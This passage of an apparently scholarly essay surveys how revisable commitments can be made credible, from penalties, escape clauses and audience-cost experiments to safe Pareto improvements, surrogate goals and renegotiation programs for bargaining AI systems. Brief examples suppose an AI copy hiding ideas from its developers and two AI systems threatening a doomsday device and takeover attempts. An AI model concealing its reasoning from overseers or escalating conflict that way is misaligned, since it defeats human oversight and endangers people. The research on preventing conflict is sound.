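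## Limiting revision by escape clauses, costs and proof

The second borrower could instead keep her freedom to review the promise while giving the lender some protection. She might agree to pay a penalty if she defaults, to limit how long she can delay repayment, or to default only after proving that she has good grounds. Economists have studied arrangements like these, mostly for governments, central banks and firms that expect to want to change course.

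### A price on breaking a promise

Suppose a caterer promises to cook for a wedding, and the couple lose $300 if she backs out. She has a one-in-five chance of discovering something that makes keeping the promise costly to her. The cost is equally likely to be $100, $200, $400 or $800. If she breaks the promise, she pays a penalty k.

If the couple know how often caterers with a given penalty back out, but cannot tell how this one would respond to each discovery, her own policy does not affect whether they hire her. She then breaks the promise whenever keeping it would cost her more than the penalty k, even if she is open-minded and judges from the standpoint of the day she made it. A promise is called bad here if keeping it costs her more than the $300 it saves the couple.

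| Penalty k | Discoveries that lead to breach | Chance of breach | Bad promises she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | all four | 0.20 | none |
| $150 | $200, $400, $800 | 0.15 | none |
| $300 | $400, $800 | 0.10 | none |
| $500 | $800 | 0.05 | $400 |
| $1,000 | none | 0 | $400, $800 |

With a penalty of $300, she breaks every bad promise and keeps all the others. But a couple who can tolerate a doubt of only 0.08 would insist on at least $400, and she would then sometimes keep a bad promise, spending $400 to save them $300.

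It matters who receives the penalty. If the caterer pays the couple $300, that covers their whole loss, so they can rely on her however often she backs out. This doesn't work for threats, because a shopkeeper who had to compensate every thief she let off would be paying people to steal. She would have to owe the penalty to a third party, as the house buyer did in Schelling's bet.

Suppose Alice, in the game of Chicken, must pay k to a third party whenever she swerves. Daring back is still worth −10p, but swerving is now worth −(1 + k), so she keeps her threat as long as p is below (1 + k)/10. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2. If her revised prior is 0.15, she then deters normal predictors, but at an expected loss of 1.5, whereas without the penalty she could have swerved and lost 1.

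Someone who foresees such losses may prefer to promise less. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) give the losses from reneging as a key reason policymakers avoid strong exchange rate commitments.

A penalty for revising a commitment can also determine which emergencies justify revision. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, considers a government that appoints a conservative central banker, who keeps inflation low but responds poorly to shocks to the economy's output. The government can still dismiss the banker, but at a loss to itself. Suppose that this loss is 9, and that a shock of size s causes the government a loss of s² if the banker ignores it. The government then lets the banker ignore shocks of up to size 3. If a shock is larger, the banker responds just enough to avoid dismissal. The public can count on low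 inflation in ordinary times, and nobody has to list the emergencies in advance.

### Costs that rise towards a deadline

Under the Boomerang protocol, an agent can revoke a commitment without penalty until the freeze time, but not afterwards. Caruana and Einav, in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, instead study a game in which two players announce what they will do on a fixed future date. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but the cost of a change rises with time. Just before the deadline, that cost exceeds anything they could gain by changing.

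In one example, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent decides whether to fight the entrant. The incumbent's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Firm enters | Firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent doesn't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The players take turns from time 0 to time 20, and a change at time t costs t. An entrant that faces a fight before time 10 will leave, because leaving gains it 10 and costs less than that. If the entrant is in and the incumbent never fights, the incumbent gets 5. If the incumbent starts to fight before time 5, the entrant leaves, and the incumbent gets 10 minus a cost of less than 5, which is better than not fighting. An early entrant can therefore expect a fight, and entering after time 5 would cost more than the 3 it could gain. So the entrant stays out from the start, and the incumbent gets 12 without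 fighting.

Neither player could bring about this outcome just by moving first. If the entrant could commit first, it would enter and the incumbent would tolerate it. If the incumbent could commit first, it would have to commit to fighting and get only 10. Caruana and Einav prove that when two players can revise often enough, the order and timing of their moves almost never affect the result. This would remove much of the reason for a commitment race, though the theorem does not extend to all games with three or more players.

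Nobody learns anything in this model, because both players know all the payoffs from the beginning. If the incumbent did make a discovery worth 4 to it, that could lead it to change its announcement at time 3 but not at time 5. The other player would need to know how much a late discovery might be worth, but not what it might be about. The drawback is that such a schedule binds an agent more tightly the longer it has thought about its commitment.

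### Limits on what the agent may do

An agent can also give up some of its options in advance and keep full discretion over the rest. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) work out how much to give up for someone who divides her money between spending now and saving. Her present needs have an urgency θ. Beforehand, she wants to weight spending by θ and saving by 1, but when the time comes, she is tempted and weights saving by only β < 1. Since only she can observe θ, no contract can refer to it, so she can only restrict her later self's choices.

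The simplest restriction is a minimum level of savings. Amador and colleagues prove that this rule is the best one if, roughly, more urgent needs do not become rarer too quickly over the relevant range. Suppose she has $100 and logarithmic utility, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The best rule then makes her save at least $44. With the most urgent needs, she would have wanted beforehand to save $40 and would be tempted to save only $35, so the rule makes her save slightly too much. With average needs, she saves $44 but would have wanted beforehand to save $50, so temptation still makes her save too little.

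The limit works because some requests could never be justified. A tempted person with urgency θ behaves like an untempted person with urgency θ/β. With β = 0.8, a tempted person at θ = 1 behaves like an untempted person at 1.25, an urgency someone could really have. Above θ = 1.2, she behaves like someone with urgency above 1.5, which nobody has. Discretion has no value above θ = 1.2, and the best limit starts to bind at a somewhat lower urgency.

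A borrower could similarly keep the right to postpone payment by up to three months for any reason, and give up the right to postpone it for longer. The lender would then know that payment could be at most three months late.

In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two other results in the paper. They showed that the best arrangement sometimes includes "money-burning", making the person throw away some of her money. This can apply even to people with the most urgent needs. Limits and penalties may therefore work best together.

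### Exceptions that the agent must prove

Some private grounds for revision can be checked at a price. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider a principal who sets rules for an agent. The agent knows better than the principal how much spending is justified but always wants to spend more. The principal can pay for an audit that reveals the justified amount without error. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may spend any amount up to the threshold, or may request an audit and receive exactly the justified amount.

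Suppose a manager may spend up to $100,000 freely. If she requests an exception, an audit sets her budget at the amount that is justified. She always wants $10,000 more than that. If $95,000 is justified, she wants $105,000, so she spends $100,000 rather than request an audit that would leave her with $95,000. If $115,000 is justified, she wants $125,000 and requests the exception, because $115,000 is closer to what she wants than $100,000 is. She therefore requests an exception only when more than $100,000 is justified.

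Auditing everyone is never best, however little audits cost. When audits are more expensive, the principal may do better to audit only middling requests, even though this lets some agents overspend unaudited. Such a scheme works only if the principal sticks to decisions that look wasteful once the facts are known. A principal who can't do this should use the escape clause whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

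In their 2016 working paper, Halac and Yared mention Germany's fiscal rule. Until 2010, its escape clause covered any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then, it has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both the clause's use and a plan to repay the extra debt.

### Discoveries that nobody could list

All four models start from a complete description of what might happen. Lohmann's central banker responds to "unforeseen contingencies", but these are output shocks of unknown size. The saver knows how urgent her needs might become, and the auditor knows what to measure. In a study of fiscal rules, Halac and Yared accept that a constitution cannot specify a response to every shock, but the government in their model only has to report which shock has occurred. An agent cannot write a clause for a hypothesis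 she has never conceived of, and she cannot calculate the best penalty or limit without some idea of how often such hypotheses will arise and how much they will matter.

A single number, the probability that an agent will break its commitments, can replace the list. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, assume that a central bank breaks its plans with a constant probability that the public knows. A counterpart needs only this probability to decide whether to rely on a commitment, but nobody knows it for an agent with no record.

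Penalties and limits work better than escape clauses when new ideas arise, because they don't specify acceptable reasons for revising. The caterer pays $300 whether her reason is a flood or a philosophical argument. Penalties and limits therefore also apply equally to good and bad reasons. To tell these apart, the parties would have to check something about the discovery after it happens.

A court could most easily check whether the idea bears on the commitment. For example, it could confirm that the shopkeeper's threat is unprofitable if she should have expected more than 2.5 confused customers a year. Her own estimate is harder to check, so a contract could let her revise only if every estimate that independent assessors consider reasonable is above 2.5. She could drop the threat if those estimates ran from three to six, but not if they ran from two to four.

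It is harder to establish whether the idea is new to the agent. A borrower could deposit a sealed list of everything she had considered when she made her promise, and nothing on the list could excuse her later. But she would leave off any excuse she already had in mind, and if she wanted plenty of excuses she would avoid thinking too hard beforehand. For an AI system, the developers could keep a copy from the day of the commitment and ask it what might change its mind. They couldn't mention the new idea, because that would make the copy aware of it. If the copy named the idea, the idea wasn't new, but if it didn't, that wouldn't prove the idea was new, because the copy might be hiding it.

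The hardest thing to rule out is that the agent went looking for an excuse. Suppose a borrower has never thought of five reasons to default and five reasons to repay. A lawyer who looks only for reasons to default will bring her five, all of them true, new and relevant. The lender could ask for a second search for reasons to repay. A contract could also disregard ideas that come from whoever gains by the revision. This is usually the person who made the promise or, in the case of a threat, the person threatened, such as a thief who pleads confusion. But a customer who really is confused makes the same plea, and the contract would disregard him too.

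Halac and Yared's rule suggests another remedy, which is to let the agent revise her commitment only as far as her grounds justify. A borrower who wants her debt cancelled might get only a three-month delay if she can prove an unforeseen hardship. She would then have less reason to look for excuses.

Demanding proof also has drawbacks. *The Limits of Verifiability* shows that tying someone's claims to evidence makes her more credible but stops her from conveying what her evidence doesn't reflect. Verification helps when the two sides' interests conflict enough, but hinders them when their interests are well aligned. A new hypothesis may have little evidence behind it at first, so a lender who trusts the borrower's aims might do better to listen without demanding proof. Proof given in public also spreads the idea. Once the shopkeeper has shown a court that some customers are confused, thieves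 can claim to be confused too.

### How people judge leaders who change course

Voters carry out an informal audit of this kind when a leader breaks a pledge. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the domestic penalty a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. It works like the penalty k, and the leader partly controls its size. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that presidents lose less approval by abandoning a vague threat than a specific one.

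Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) tested whether giving a reason reduces the penalty for backing down from a threat. In their survey experiment, a president threatens to use force and then backs down, in some versions after citing new information. Approval was 39% for a president who cited new information and 33% for one who had never planned to get involved. The difference was not statistically significant, but the president had not lost support by threatening and then retreating.

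Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, extended the design to broken promises. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and described a country that had invaded its neighbour. The president either threatened to send troops or promised to stay out, and then either followed through or did the opposite. Some respondents also read that the president had received new information about US interests and that military experts agreed with the change. The table shows how many approved.

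| What the president did | No reason given | New information cited | President who reached the same outcome consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% | 53% |

Without a reason, the president lost 22 points for breaking the threat and 12 for breaking the promise. With a reason, the president who abandoned the threat scored 14 points higher than one who had never made it, and the president who broke the promise scored about the same as one who had threatened force and used it. In a follow-up survey that tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately, each helped.

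New information raised approval by 36 points for the broken threat but only 10 for the broken promise. Respondents who were given no reason were already somewhat more likely to assume that the president had learned something when the broken pledge was a promise. Levy and colleagues also suspect that people understood the promise as one to stay out "at this time".

The result for threats has replicated better than the result for promises. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication, again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but found none for breaking the promise to stay out. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) that justifying a retreat reduced the penalty among supporters of both parties. Backing down on trade may carry no penalty. Clark reports in *Trade Rage* that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened tariffs but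 generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay the tariffs' costs.

Researchers disagree about what people are punishing. Levy and colleagues found that respondents cared most about whether other countries would believe the president in future, and that judgments of competence mattered less. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a summary of another experiment, attributes a 28% drop in approval to apparent incompetence and far less to inconsistency. The disagreement matters for awareness growth because a president who cites new intelligence looks well informed, whereas one who admits that nobody had considered an obvious possibility may look incompetent.

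The presidents in these experiments also learned facts about whether a war would serve the national interest, a question they must already have had in mind. An open-minded president would not reopen the policy because of such facts, so the public seems most willing to excuse a kind of revision that open-minded agents do not make.

A respectable reason can probably remove most of the penalty here too. A counterpart who relies on the penalty should therefore ask how easily the maker could find such a reason, which need not be the real one. *Justifying Dissent* argues that a credible study can make people more willing to voice an unpopular opinion without changing their convictions, because they can attribute the opinion to the study.

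The respondents also had no personal stake in whether the president kept the commitment. A lender who has lost money may agree that the borrower had an excellent reason to default and still refuse to lend to her again. Two AI systems bargaining with each other may have no voters watching them, so they would need some other way to impose a penalty.

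## Pledges that cover policies not yet conceived

Penalties, limits and audits restrict how far an agent can depart from a particular promise or threat. Two parties can instead make a pledge that covers whatever policies they end up with. For example, Carla and Ben demanded 67 and 50 of their 100 units, which led to a war in which each lost 100. They could have agreed beforehand that each would still demand whatever share seemed right, but that both would go home and leave the units where they were if the demands added up to more than 100.

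They then get 0 each instead of −100 if their demands are incompatible, and what they would have got anyway if their demands are compatible. If Carla later hears of a theory of fairness that entitles her to 80, she can demand 80 without amending the agreement, because it doesn't specify how much anyone should demand.

### Safe Pareto improvements

An agreement like this is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whichever original policies they would have used. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives a general definition. (The agenda dates from 2026 and sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems.) Let p be the list of the parties' original policies, P the set of all such lists under consideration, and uᵢ(p) the payoff to party i when everyone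 follows p. A transformation f, which turns each list of policies into a new one, is an SPI if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in P.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) also requires that somebody does strictly better under at least one p, which rules out pledges that change nothing.

In Carla and Ben's case, p is a pair of demands. If the demands add up to 100 or less, f changes nothing. If they add up to more, f gives Carla and Ben 0 each instead of −100. This completes the proof, which requires no information about why Carla demands what she does.

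DiGiovanni is considering parties who are unsure which policy they will want to follow after more thought. Extending an SPI to policies that nobody has conceived of goes a step further, and is an inference from the words "every p". The inference seems sound as long as P is defined by a general description rather than a list. DiGiovanni and colleagues, for example, let each party choose from a set of computer programs that read the other side's program and return one of the available actions. One can prove something about all such programs after thinking of only a few. Similarly, the Alice who committed to accepting any offer above 20% had never heard of Yudkowsky's policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time, but a set containing every rule for answering offers includes his policy whether or not she knows of it.

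An open-minded agent can therefore revise her demands without changing the pledge. Her counterpart also has to do less of the guesswork that makes revisable commitments hard to rely on. Ben may have no idea what Carla will demand in ten years, but he can still be sure that, whatever she demands, he will do at least as well as he would have against the same demand without the pledge.

That guarantee holds only for the same demand, and the pledge may change what Carla demands. With war as the alternative, she lowered her demand to 50 once r, the share of counterparts she should have expected to hold Ben's idea of fairness, passed about 1/10. With the pledge in place, insisting on 67 is worth 67(1 − r), so she keeps demanding 67 until r passes about 1/4. Suppose she estimates r at 1/5 and Ben keeps demanding 50. They both get 0, whereas without the pledge she would have lowered her demand and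 each would have got 50. The definition is still satisfied, since 0 is better than −100 for the demands they made. To rule this out, Carla would also have to revise her demands as if war were still the alternative, and whether Ben would believe that is a separate problem.

### Surrogate goals

The idea began as a way to deal with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a blog post in 2017. An agent adds a surrogate goal to draw threats away from its real interests, which are not harmed if the surrogate goal is thwarted.

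In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an Alice who wants money but cares more about staying alive, and a Bob who might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. This does not prevent extortion, since Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the new threat, nobody dies. Baumann tentatively suggests that people's fury at flag burning might work similarly, with the flag standing in for the country.

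The sphere is a good choice because spheres of that size almost never occur, so Alice can ignore the goal until somebody threatens her. "Prevent murder" wouldn't work as well, since Bob could thwart it by killing her. Baumann also wants Bob to be able to thwart the goal by degrees, for instance by making a bigger sphere. Otherwise, to raise the stakes, Bob might threaten to kill her as well as make the sphere.

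The hardest requirement is that surrogate threats should be about as attractive to Bob as the ones they replace. If they are much less attractive, Alice's change leaves him worse off, and he might punish her for it by harming what she really cares about. If they are much more attractive, she will face more of them.

DiGiovanni's agenda, drawing on joint work with several colleagues, formalizes this requirement. A surrogate threat is a threat to bring about an outcome that costs the threatener something but does not harm the target's original goal. The target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, she is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. DiGiovanni usually sets α just above 1, so that the threatener slightly prefers the surrogate. Alice only has to respond to surrogate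 threats in this way and does not have to change her values.

Suppose Bob makes a demand that is worth 3 to him and would cost Alice 3. Carrying out the ordinary threat would cost Bob 1.1 and Alice 10. Carrying out the surrogate threat would cost Bob 1 and, by her original values, cost Alice nothing. Here α is 1.1. Alice gives in to either kind of threat with probability c, and Bob carries out any threat that she resists. His average payoff is

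3c − 1.1(1 − c) from the ordinary threat and 3c − (1 − c) from the surrogate threat,

so switching to the surrogate gains him 0.1(1 − c). It gains Alice 10(1 − c), since she no longer suffers the harm when she resists.

| Chance that Alice gives in | Threat | Bob's average payoff | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | ordinary | 1.77 | −5.1 |
| 0.7 | surrogate | 1.80 | −2.1 |
| 0.4 | ordinary | 0.54 | −7.2 |
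| 0.4 | surrogate | 0.60 | −1.2 |

Suppose Alice gives in to threats with probability 0.7, then learns of a policy for resisting extortion that she had never considered and lowers that probability to 0.4. This makes Bob worse off than before, but both of them still do better with the surrogate threat than with the ordinary one. Switching to the surrogate threat is now worth twice as much to each of them, because Alice resists twice as often.

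This works only if she revises both responses together. If she toughened only her response to surrogate threats, Bob would compare 0.60 with 1.77 and go back to threatening her life. So her pledge has to keep the two responses at the same level without specifying what that level is.

DiGiovanni calls this only an approximate SPI, and in the example it can leave Alice worse off. Bob gains from an ordinary threat if c, the chance that Alice gives in, is above about 0.27, and from a surrogate threat if c is above 0.25. If c is 0.26, he would not make an ordinary threat but would make a surrogate one for a small gain, and Alice would lose 0.78 on average instead of nothing. "Every p" therefore has to exclude cases where c is between 0.25 and about 0.27.

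Alice may not know where the band lies. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this as a main obstacle, because one side or the other will usually be unsure how attractive the two kinds of threat are. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much he would lose by carrying out each kind of threat, for example through damage to his reputation. If Bob would lose 0.9 by carrying out the ordinary threat, but Alice believed he would lose 1.1, he would ignore a surrogate that made him lose 1.

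### Delegates with new instructions

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the idea its present name and its first formal theory. They expanded the theory in a 2022 journal version. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do and trusts its judgment. The parliaments cannot predict how the commissions will play, or even assign probabilities to what they might do.

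Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. If both have armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's listed first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same, except that if both make demands, the result is a harmless quarrel between their leaders, worth 1 to each. But a country without an army gets −5 if its neighbour has one, so each does better by arming, whatever the other does. If left to themselves, both commissions arm, which makes war possible.

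The parliaments can avoid war by giving their commissions new instructions. Each tells its commission to raise no army and to treat a quarrel between leaders as if it were worth −3, provided that the other parliament does the same. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the table above and can bargain as hard as they would have with armies. If both demand the desert, they treat the result as the worst outcome in the table, but each country gets 1 instead of −3.

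The new game is an SPI if every country is certain to do at least as well as when the commissions play the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions to prove that it is. Assumption 1 is that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do) and that removing such an action doesn't change how they play. This removes the unarmed options from the original game. Assumption 2 is that representatives play isomorphic games in matching ways once no dominated actions remain. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which concerns commitments that others can verify only afterwards, uses nearly the same assumption about isomorphic games.

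In DiGiovanni's notation, P here contains every way of playing games that satisfies the two assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer express this in terms of models. A parliament may have several models of how its commission thinks and not know which is right, but it should still prefer the new instructions if they do at least as well under every model and better under some. Similarly, if a commission discovered a new theory of bargaining after the parliaments had signed, and the theory satisfied the assumptions, the commission would apply it to both versions of the table alike and the parliaments would have no reason to reopen the deal.

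Sometimes one side can make such a change alone. In another example, two players each send out a robot. The first player's robot steals from a shared resource, so the other robot guards it, which slows both of them down. If the first player forbids her robot to steal, the guarding stops and both players gain. But the robots also disagree about which of two projects to work on, and the ban would change what each has at stake in that dispute. She therefore adjusts her robot's goals until the dispute looks the same as before. A surrogate goal is also meant to remove the harm from a conflict without changing who is likely to win it.

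### Renegotiation programs

Carla and Ben's agreement resembles another kind of SPI, the renegotiation program. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a successor. Each submits a program to a central server. A's original program demands a 50% share no matter what. B's demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. If they submit these programs, B's sets off the device.

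Each can wrap its original program in a renegotiation program instead. DiGiovanni and colleagues set out the steps, which for A are as follows.

1. Check whether B has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, follow the original program.
2. If so, work out what would happen if both original programs ran against each other.
3. Look up which outcome, at least as good for both sides, A would propose in place of that result, and which one B would propose.
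4. If the proposals match, carry out A's part of the proposed outcome. If they don't, do what the original program would have done.

In the example, the original commitments clash, and both sides propose that each attempt to take over without any doomsday device. This is not a good outcome, but both prefer it to the device. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, whether or not the other is willing to renegotiate.

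DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this gives an SPI for any renegotiation rule that never makes either side worse off and sometimes makes one better off. The proof is immediate because the original program is just an input. If A came to think it deserved 60%, it could replace the original program and keep the wrapper. If B then lowered its demand to 40%, the demands would be compatible and the last two steps would change nothing.

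How well the wrapper handles discoveries depends on how its author writes the rule. In a milder example from the same paper, two AI assistants must agree on one of three slots for a meeting. Each prefers a different slot, and both would accept the third. A rule might list the known clashes, such as "if one insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, meet in slot 3". If one assistant then discovers a free slot 4 and insists on it, the list doesn't cover that clash, and the meeting doesn't happen. A more general rule, "whenever the slots differ, meet in slot 3", would have covered it.

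### Discoveries outside the set

Even a general rule may fail when a discovery changes the game itself, not just how a party plays it. DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem assumes that everyone knows the game's actions and payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise start from a fixed payoff table.

Bob might discover a threat with no surrogate equivalent. Suppose he learns a secret about Alice, and publishing it would lower his payoff by only 0.5 and hers by 10. If she gives in 70% of the time, threatening to publish it is worth 1.95 to him, compared with 1.80 for the sphere, so her surrogate no longer protects her. Baumann proposes a "surrogate goal function", a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for every set of circumstances. Such a rule might find a surrogate for which carrying out the threat lowers Bob's payoff by 0.45. But Alice can't apply the rule to a new kind of threat until she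 is aware of it, and she may first learn of it from Bob.

For Aliceland and Bobbesia, the equivalent would be a naval blockade that neither parliament had thought of. If blockading is worse than invading whatever the other country does, Assumption 1 removes it and nothing changes. Otherwise, the original game has an option that the commissions' new game lacks, so the two games are no longer isomorphic. Assumption 2 may still be true, but it can't be used to compare them.

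A different problem arises if the supposedly harmless outcome turns out to do harm. Alice gains from the surrogate as long as she loses less from the sphere than the 10 she would lose otherwise. If making it released a poison that harmed her by 12, she would lose 2 more every time Bob carried out the surrogate threat instead of the ordinary one. Both assumptions could still hold after such a discovery, but the requirement that each new outcome be at least as good as the one it replaces would fail. For example, the commissions might play exactly as predicted, but if a quarrel between leaders turned out to be worth −5, the countries would have done better to fight.

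Unexpected benefits can break the same requirement, as a scheme from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrates. Two drivers in a version of Chicken first choose token moves on paper, having committed themselves to act and pay each other according to the result. One of them has a spare option, conceding, that gives her 0 and her opponent 8. She would never choose it in the ordinary game, because swerving is always better for her. By drawing on this outcome and on side payments, the drivers can turn every payoff v into

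0.5v + 2.5.

Each driver then loses 2 instead of 9 in a crash, and the most that either can normally win stays at 5. Since the new game is isomorphic to the old one, they should play it the same way. But the formula raises only payoffs below 5. If the drivers discovered a manoeuvre that would have given one of them 7, the formula would reduce this to 6, so the pledge would leave her worse off.

Another of their schemes adds the same amount to every payoff. The drivers always carry out an outcome with the highest possible total, divide that total so that each gets the payoff the tokens show, and sell an outsider the right to anything left over. In a game where each driver loses 9 in a crash and every other outcome gives the two a total of 6, 24 is left over whenever the tokens show a crash. An outsider who expected this once in 36 games would pay up to 2/3, which gives each driver 1/3 whatever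 they do next. The driver with the new manoeuvre would keep both her 7 and the 1/3, provided that the total from the outcome they carry out is still high enough to cover this.

The parties may also change their minds about what they value. Suppose that, after instructing the commissions, both parliaments come to think war is ten times worse than they had believed, with a payoff of −30 instead of −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the original game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each country demands the desert a quarter of the time. With war at −30, the equilibrium rate falls to one time in 31. The commissions, working with −3, would still demand the desert a quarter of the time. Aliceland might then refrain and get 0 while Bobbesia demands, when both would otherwise have refrained and got 1 each. Assumption 2 does not rule this out, because rescaling cannot turn one set of payoffs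 into the other.

The parliaments could have avoided this by telling the commissions to treat a quarrel as just as bad as war, without giving a number. The instruction would then have adjusted as the parliaments' values changed. Baumann considers an extreme version for surrogate goals, in which Alice cares about whatever surrogate she would choose if she could work out all the details. But nobody can threaten a goal that is still undetermined, so Bob may return to threatening her life. Like the shopkeeper who leaves her wiser self undefined, Alice can allow for later discoveries only by giving Bob less information to act on.

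Assumption 2 can fail if names and settings matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge Schelling's observation that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, but they assume that such effects are irrelevant. If the commissions learned that voters would never forgive a leader who came home with nothing, they might demand the desert more often with leaders than with armies, even though the numbers in their instructions were the same.

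Assumption 1 depends on the representatives having no way to make binding commitments of their own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the assumption rules out cooperation. But two representatives who discovered how to make binding deals might well cooperate. A commission that found a new way to commit itself could use options that the parliaments had rejected as dominated, and then nobody could say how it would have played the original game.

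### Regretting the pledge

An agent may also come to regret the pledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it for this reason. Once Alice really cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to delete that goal so that nobody can threaten it, or to protect it with another surrogate. Baumann replies that Alice could commit to leaving her goals alone, but adds in a footnote that there may be other reasons to change them "that we haven't discovered yet".

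An updateless Alice would not need to change her goals if taking threats of spheres seriously is the best policy for staying alive. But if she is open-minded, a discovery may lead her to withdraw the pledge. Suppose she discovers that there are opportunists who would never risk a death threat, which is illegal, but would happily threaten to make a sphere. If she gives in 70% of the time, the pledge saves her 3 for every ordinary threatener it deflects and loses her 2.1 for every opportunist it attracts. She withdraws it if she thinks she should have expected more than about 1.4 opportunists for each ordinary threatener. If she gives in 40% of the time, that threshold rises to five. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory takes the list of players as given, so its assumptions do not address this case.

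She might instead discover a better arrangement. Oesterheld and Conitzer guarantee only that the new instructions beat the default of letting the commissions play the original game. Oesterheld has since pointed out that some third set of instructions might beat both, a gap DiGiovanni discusses in his agenda. The journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* also proves that, in some games, no SPI can match what the parties would get on average from an ordinary agreement. To recognise such an agreement, the parties need to know how likely their representatives would have been to reach each outcome. Parties that made an SPI because they lacked these probabilities may regret it once they have them.

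If Alice can withdraw her pledge, Bob has to allow for the chance that she already has. Suppose again that she gives in 70% of the time, and that she would ignore a surrogate threat after withdrawing. If the pledge still stands, a surrogate threat gains Bob 0.03 more than an ordinary one. If she has withdrawn it, he gets −1 instead of 1.77. He therefore goes back to ordinary threats once he thinks the chance that she has withdrawn is more than about 1%.

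DiGiovanni suggests using a higher α to compensate the threatener for such risks. If Alice chose a surrogate for which Bob would lose 0.55 by carrying out the threat, half his loss from the ordinary threat, he would tolerate a doubt of nearly 7%. But she would attract more opportunists, because surrogate threats would be worth making against anyone who gives in more than about 15% of the time, compared with 27% for ordinary threats.

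## Whether others will accept such pledges

Bob might refuse Alice's pledge even if he knew she would never withdraw it. An SPI makes nobody worse off, whatever their original policies, but a party deciding alone might still choose not to take part.

Under Carla and Ben's agreement, both go home if their demands clash. Ben may worry that once he has signed, Carla will demand 80 instead of 67, because a clash would no longer lead to war. He may also worry that people who haven't signed will think signers are easy to push around and demand more of him. The agreement does not protect him from a war with them.

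He and Carla may also want different agreements. If she has the stronger army, she might propose a lottery in which her chance of getting the units equals her chance of winning a war, while he proposes tossing a coin. If neither gives way, they fight after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

How much harder people would bargain depends on how much the pledge reduces their losses from conflict. Baumann models a ransom demand as a Nash bargaining problem. If the threatener is certain to carry out his threat, the ransom is half the difference between what the target would lose and what he would lose himself. With the earlier figures for Alice and Bob, switching to the sphere raises the ransom only from (10 − 1.1)/2 = 4.45 to (10 − 1)/2 = 4.50. Carla, who no longer faces a war, has far more reason to raise her demand.

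In the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the forum version of DiGiovanni's agenda, a reader doubted that capable agents would need such pledges. The reader argued that smart agents could follow a policy that gives nobody a reason to threaten them, and would then split things fairly. The reply was that another agent may have committed to a threat before learning their policy, because it expected a different one.

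### What the agent would otherwise have demanded

DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that a counterpart might insist on before taking part. An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it would make the same demand whether or not the counterpart took part. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the demand it would have made had it known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part.

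In the notation for SPIs, pᵢ is the original policy that party i brings to the pledge. Participation independence requires that i would still have chosen pᵢ if the others had used their original policies without the pledge. Foreknowledge independence requires that i would still have chosen pᵢ if i had *believed* they would do so. Both conditions also require that the pledge itself leave i's demand unchanged. DiGiovanni regards these definitions as provisional.

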